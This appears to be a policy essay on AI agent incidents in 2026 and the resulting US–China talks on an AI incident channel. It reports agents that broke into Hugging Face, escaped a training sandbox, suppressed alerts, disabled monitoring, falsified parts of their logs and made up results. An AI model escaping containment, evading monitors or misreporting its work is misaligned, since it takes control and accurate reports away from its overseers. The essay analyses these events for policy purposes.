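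These numbers are all invented, but they show how two governments could read the same accurate report and fear very different things. The disagreement also affects the remedy. A company that blames its sandbox will build a better one and otherwise continue as before, which is simple learning in Nye's sense. Only someone who thinks the models themselves are a problem has a reason to ask how fast to build the next ones.

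### What the companies did

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test systems, required monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning, and told staff to halt an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned run of this kind on hold. It attributed its new safeguards partly to the Hugging Face attack and partly to the hacking abilities of its upcoming model, Astra.

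The pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra the following week. On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, beyond the 30 minutes in the company's new rule. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

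Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international log of AI incidents, also mentions a temporary halt in training and changes to the company's organisation. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, cited the July attack when he called for the whole industry to slow down. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports his estimate that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

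Outside scrutiny may be one of the more lasting changes. On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release (Mills 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Independent evaluators could make outsiders less dependent on what companies choose to publish, if the evaluators are allowed to report what they find.

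The technical problem remained unsolved by then. According to Bonta's complaint, cited in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, he says, the company found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

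### What American officials did

American states acted more forcefully than Washington. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). California's suit asks a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the state would gain far more from an enforceable order. The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and it could take years.

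Federal action was weaker or harder to connect with the break-ins. The White House accord of September was not binding. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. According to Axios, that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure could not have prompted it.

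### What Beijing could conclude

In the published accounts of the summer's break-ins, American companies or a British institute were testing American models. Chinese officials could read these accounts as easily as anyone else, but could not learn from them whether their own country faces the same danger. OpenAI thinks it does, and expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Chinese companies are among the leading makers of models that anyone can download.

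Beijing's earlier positions gave it grounds for two opposite conclusions about the break-ins. Its AI safety framework had already warned of loss of control, so a swarm of agents that worked around its limits would have confirmed a danger that Chinese experts had described. But Beijing also suspected that American warnings were pretexts for holding China back, and American critics had their own doubts about the companies. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a public split over whether OpenAI's disclosure was an admission or an advertisement. Someone in Beijing who saw it as an advertisement could point out that the attack showed how capable the models were, and that Amodei's proposed slowdown would come while American companies led. Beijing could also have adopted California's reading and concluded that an American company had been negligent and China need only be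 more careful.

Beijing agreed in September to talk with Washington about AI, which suggests that it did not dismiss the subject, though it had been discussing AI with foreign governments for years. The agreement does not show which of these lessons Chinese leaders drew.

Suspicion can affect how people interpret such an event. In October the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandbox test, according to The Vanguard USA. If an American model had tried to send a file to a server in California, most people would probably have called it a malfunction, but a file bound for Beijing looks like spying. A Chinese company that found a similar fault in its own model would therefore have a strong reason to keep quiet. Cohere's claim also calls for caution because the company competes with Alibaba.

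OpenAI and Anthropic had reported these events publicly, so the rivals had common knowledge that the events had happened, but not yet of what they meant or how frightened the other side was.

### The argument over warning shots

A warning shot is a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that shows people a larger danger. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot "for us and for the world". The published reports on the summer's incidents record no deaths or injuries, and AISI found no real-world harm from its own, so the harm was small compared with what people fear. Such a shock is useful if it can bring about rules that would otherwise come only after a disaster.

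Events after July give this view some support. Before the attack, no company had published a detailed account of its agents breaking into another firm on their own. By November, two of the leading laboratories had paused work, outside investigators had examined one of them, and a state had gone to court. Wilkinson and colleagues advise having treaty drafts ready before a crisis, on the assumption that governments can use such moments if they are prepared. After July, however, the companies directly involved changed their policies fastest, since they could act alone and had reason to fear lawsuits.

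Relying on further warnings would be reckless if none came. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, subtitled her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence "It’s a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". There are technical reasons to take that seriously. People learned so much about the July attack because the agents left thousands of messages and pages of reasoning, and because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. More capable agents might attack unnoticed, or falsify more than a few lines of their logs. The damage could also jump straight from trivial to enormous, since the same flaw can exist on millions of computers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents won't swarm and escape from tests, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent this.

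Another danger is that people will get used to such events. According to The Decoder, METR had already counted 44 cases in which agents built by leading companies did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. Later cases will make less of an impression than the first, especially if nobody is hurt. AISI describes a version of this in its own work, where it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. The September escape at OpenAI, after two months of tighter security, could persuade people that escapes are a normal part of testing. It could also persuade them that the first remedies were inadequate, and OpenAI's second pause suggests that the company partly drew that conclusion.

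People who expect AI disasters may also see them where there are none. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought "SI", or superintelligence, might be responsible. Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the aviation agency's failure to a router installation and JPMorgan's to a software bug, while Microsoft blamed a network capacity problem. A few more false alarms could make officials slower to believe a real one.

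METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and study their training data. Officials could then learn from a series of small failures without waiting for one that frightened everybody, much as Nye thought defenders could learn from everyday hacking.

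## The US–China channel for AI incidents

When OpenAI realised in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it could tell the victim, another American company. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital or power grid, Washington would have had no agreed way to pass on the news. Two months later, the American and Chinese governments promised to create one. No AI accident had yet badly hurt either country, so the promise bears on the claim that rivals must see a catastrophe before they act together.

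### Talks that began in Geneva and lapsed

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been meeting unofficially since 2019, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits them with helping to prepare for the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks much like earlier ones on climate, as a way to steady the overall relationship, while the United States wanted to manage specific security risks.

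That August, a Chinese press release pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, but the talks had not resumed by the spring of 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of how the channel was staffed.

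The main result of that period was the statement of November 2024 in which Biden and Xi affirmed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, calls it the first substantive joint statement by the two presidents on AI and national security. He concedes that it may sound like an easy agreement to reach. Neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, so neither gave anything up. But in July 2026 Asia Society still described it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

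Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They did so while Washington was accusing China of theft. In a White House memo Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, alleged that Chinese groups were stealing the most advanced American AI through "industrial-scale" operations (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). A few months later, Kratsios met China's science minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles on new technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

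The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first formal round on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, as part of the regular trade consultations.

The presidents agreed in May to hold talks, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have prompted that agreement. It may have helped turn a general conversation into a plan for a channel. As with the 1963 hotline, the idea already existed. Before the May summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings was recommending official channels and some sharing of information about safety incidents. But in October Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account that publishes commentary for Chinese state media, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months earlier. It described a model escaping control as the case in which both governments would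 need to know the facts at once.

### Two texts and two names

On the day the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that it had produced no formal AI agreement. That evening the White House released a fact sheet, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They differ in small ways:

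| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also claimed the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text did not mention this. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" probably cover the same events. Researchers normally use it for a hypothetical machine far more capable than people, and by that definition no incident would qualify yet, including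 the Hugging Face attack.

The word "incident", which both texts use, is a bigger problem. Neither text defines it.

### What the governments promised

Bessent gave some details on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes parts of the speech. He said either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, and that he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

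Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains this commitment. Bessent also did not explain whether a person could approve an operation as a whole or a commander would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

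Xi came close to Bessent's version but mentioned no military limits. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) has him calling on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it always stays under human control. Most of the detail in the promises therefore comes from one side:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
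|---|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Prompt warnings of serious incidents | Bessent, 10 November | Not spelled out in the September text |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent "expects" it | Not in the September text |
| A person involved in major military operations | Bessent, 20 November | General words about human control |
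| Limits on developing AI | None | None |

At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated in writing the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), which they could do without further negotiation. The United States and China have not put their newer understanding on military AI in writing, and until China confirms it, nobody can be sure that both leaders think they agreed to the same thing.

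Some Americans had wanted much more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who proposed safety agreements that would limit China's development of AI and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither idea had much chance with Trump, who said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which it presents as a modest but vital aim.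 The phrase recalls Nye's concurrence of beliefs.

In the second half of November, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next round of talks for the 27th. By the end of the month, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting had taken place or that the channel was open. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two governments had also not explained how the military understanding would work.

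### What counts as an incident

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, gave AFP three possible meanings of "incident": a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, and a market crash. He also asked who would sit at each end of the line. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

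The channel's usefulness would depend on how it defines an incident. If the definition covered every case of an agent exceeding its limits, officials would have to pass on all of the more than 80 in California's complaint against OpenAI, and officials who receive many trivial notices may stop reading them. If it required deaths or destruction, nothing in the published accounts of the summer of 2026 would have qualified, including the break-in at Hugging Face. A workable definition would probably have to depend on whether an AI system had entered somebody else's network without permission, because the victim then starts to wonder who sent it.

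玉渊谭天 wants the two governments to first agree what counts as a major risk and which behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, and then to set what each side must report, how quickly and with what information. The account also wants consequences for a side that fails to report. The telephone line would then come with an obligation to report, which is more than either official text promises.

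Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the existing lines, including the leaders' hotline and a link between the defence ministries, fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. In one of its examples, a hijacked AI system is attacking infrastructure in several countries. An American official would need to reach a Chinese counterpart within hours who could understand the technical explanation, and a general on duty may not understand it.

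Resilience may be the hardest of the four. Beijing suspended its defence hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A line that a government cuts to express anger is most likely to be out of service when both sides need it. The two sides agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A new military working group on crisis communication met for the first time on 2 and 3 November 2026.

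Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend copying arrangements such as the maritime agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Attaching AI to the trade consultations helps with regularity, because the trade officials already meet often. These officials also have their presidents' attention, which the Geneva team lacked once the administration changed. But the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and a dispute over tariffs could stop the AI talks as well.

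### Companies that do not have to report

A government can warn its rival only about what it knows. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a column Project Syndicate distributed in October, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue that leading AI companies in both countries do not yet supply the information the channel would need. Lee studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and Hedlin is an AI policy researcher.

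In the United States, no federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The companies that signed September's White House accord promised to find and fix safety problems, but the accord does not require them to notify a regulator or meet a deadline. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report breaches and AI-related hacking, but another body would have to enforce its recommendations.

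The US government also has little capacity to check what companies tell it. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, at $15 million, against almost $90 million for Britain's AISI. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers.

China has the opposite problem. Its government can order companies to do almost anything, and the Cyberspace Administration has recently demanded safety tests and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share supervision, some of them lack technical skill, and no central body specialises in AI safety. Many of the best experts work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal records. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release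 of the most capable systems, but Lee and Hedlin think the government will eventually have to require testing before release.

Chinese companies also publish many models that anyone can download and run. After publishing a model, a company can see much less of how people use or misuse it. Beijing could therefore fail to report an incident with a Chinese model because neither the government nor the developer knew about it. Lee and Hedlin suggest building on a scheme from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia. The scheme sorts models into green for those that are safe to publish in full, yellow for staged release or restricted access, and red for those that the developer holds back for review.

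Lee and Hedlin's argument is persuasive because it does not depend on bad faith. OpenAI did not understand what its agents had done until a week after the July attack ended, so even an honest American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report during the attack.

### Whether a warning would be believed

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by AFP, asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent inside the other's sensitive networks was not part of a deliberate attack. A channel would let a government deny an attack faster, but a government that had ordered one could send the same denial.

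To use invented numbers, suppose Beijing finds an American AI agent in its power grid and at first sees a 40 per cent chance of a deliberate attack and a 60 per cent chance of an accident. Its view after a warning from Washington, or after silence, depends on how often it expects Washington to report a real accident and how often it expects Washington to disguise an attack as one.

| What Beijing assumes about Washington | Chance of an attack after a warning | Chance of an attack after silence |
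|---|---|---|
| Reports 80% of accidents, disguises 10% of attacks | 8% | 75% |
| Reports 80% of accidents, disguises 80% of attacks | 40% | 40% |
| Reports 20% of accidents, disguises 10% of attacks | 25% | 43% |

In the first row, for example, the probability of an accident followed by a warning is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of an attack disguised by a warning is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Given a warning, the chance of an attack is therefore 0.04 / 0.52, or 8 per cent. In the second row, Beijing expects the same warning either way, so it learns nothing from receiving one.

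The right-hand column contains a less obvious danger. If Beijing believes the channel works well, it will find silence alarming. But Washington may be silent because an American company has told it nothing, which is the situation Lee and Hedlin describe and the third row represents. If companies don't report incidents to Washington, a channel that the two presidents have celebrated could make an accident look more like an attack than it would with no channel at all. This danger is smaller if Chinese officials know how little American companies are required to report, which they can learn from the American press.

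Both sides have considerable suspicion to overcome. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS) recounts that Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database classed a vulnerability in the model as a planted "backdoor". In the same commentary, Tsinghua CISS complains that Washington keeps adding sanctions and export controls while asking for talks on shared risks, but admits that Beijing had published no clear agenda of its own for the talks. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

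Washington could make a warning more credible by sending evidence with it, such as the agent's logs, the name of the company and a way to shut the agent down. Some agents had falsified small parts of the July logs, but a forger would have to invent thousands of consistent messages. Personal contact may also help. According to an article in Lawfare, the American general Mark Milley allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that if the United States were going to attack, "I'm going to call you ahead of time." Such a promise depends on trust in the person who makes it, and AI officials on the two sides have hardly met.

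Tsinghua CISS mentions the encouraging detail that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI reportedly helped contain the American agents in the Hugging Face attack. Nobody had to negotiate that help, because the model was free to download.

### A safeguard or a cheap promise

The September agreement may show that rivals can prepare for a danger before it has hurt them both. The two governments had different names for the technology and were accusing each other of theft and hacking, yet they agreed on a channel within about ten weeks of the first widely known escape. The talks also continued through an early dispute. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing protested, but three days later Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety. In 2014, by contrast, Beijing had suspended cooperation on cyber issues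 when Washington charged five Chinese officers. Xi also wanted progress on trade and Taiwan, though, so he had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly.

The governments may instead have agreed to talk because doing so required almost no concessions. They accepted no limits on development, named no staff and did not define what counts as an incident. Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Chan thinks Trump could approve the talks partly because he was confident that the United States was ahead, which suggests that his interest might fade if China caught up. China's approach to the Geneva talks as a way to steady the relationship also fits this explanation.

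Based on the evidence to the end of November, the second reading explains everything that happened, and the first adds a motive that nobody outside the two governments can confirm. But an agreement that requires little of either side can still be useful, as the 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union was, although that hotline had equipment and operators and was open about ten weeks after the agreement was signed.

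Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that fatal AI mistakes "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". But he also wants governments to work out now how AI errors could start or prolong a war, which suggests he thinks they can learn something before a catastrophe.

The governments' later conduct could help distinguish the two readings if it required them to give something up. The clearest sign that the channel is a real safeguard would be a government reporting an accident of its own that the other had not discovered, since it would be admitting negligence to a rival to reduce a shared danger. Keeping the channel open through a serious crisis over Taiwan would also suggest a real safeguard, because closing it would be a tempting way to protest. Using it only to complain about the other side's hackers would suggest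 that it is not a real safeguard, as would another year of meetings without a definition of an incident.

Outsiders may never see some of this evidence. Governments would probably keep a successful warning secret, as Kennedy kept his promise to remove the missiles from Turkey secret, while a failure might become obvious to everyone. Domestic rules are easier to observe. If Congress or the White House required American companies to report serious incidents, or Beijing gave one agency the power and the experts to investigate them, that government would be accepting political or commercial disadvantages to create something the channel cannot work without.
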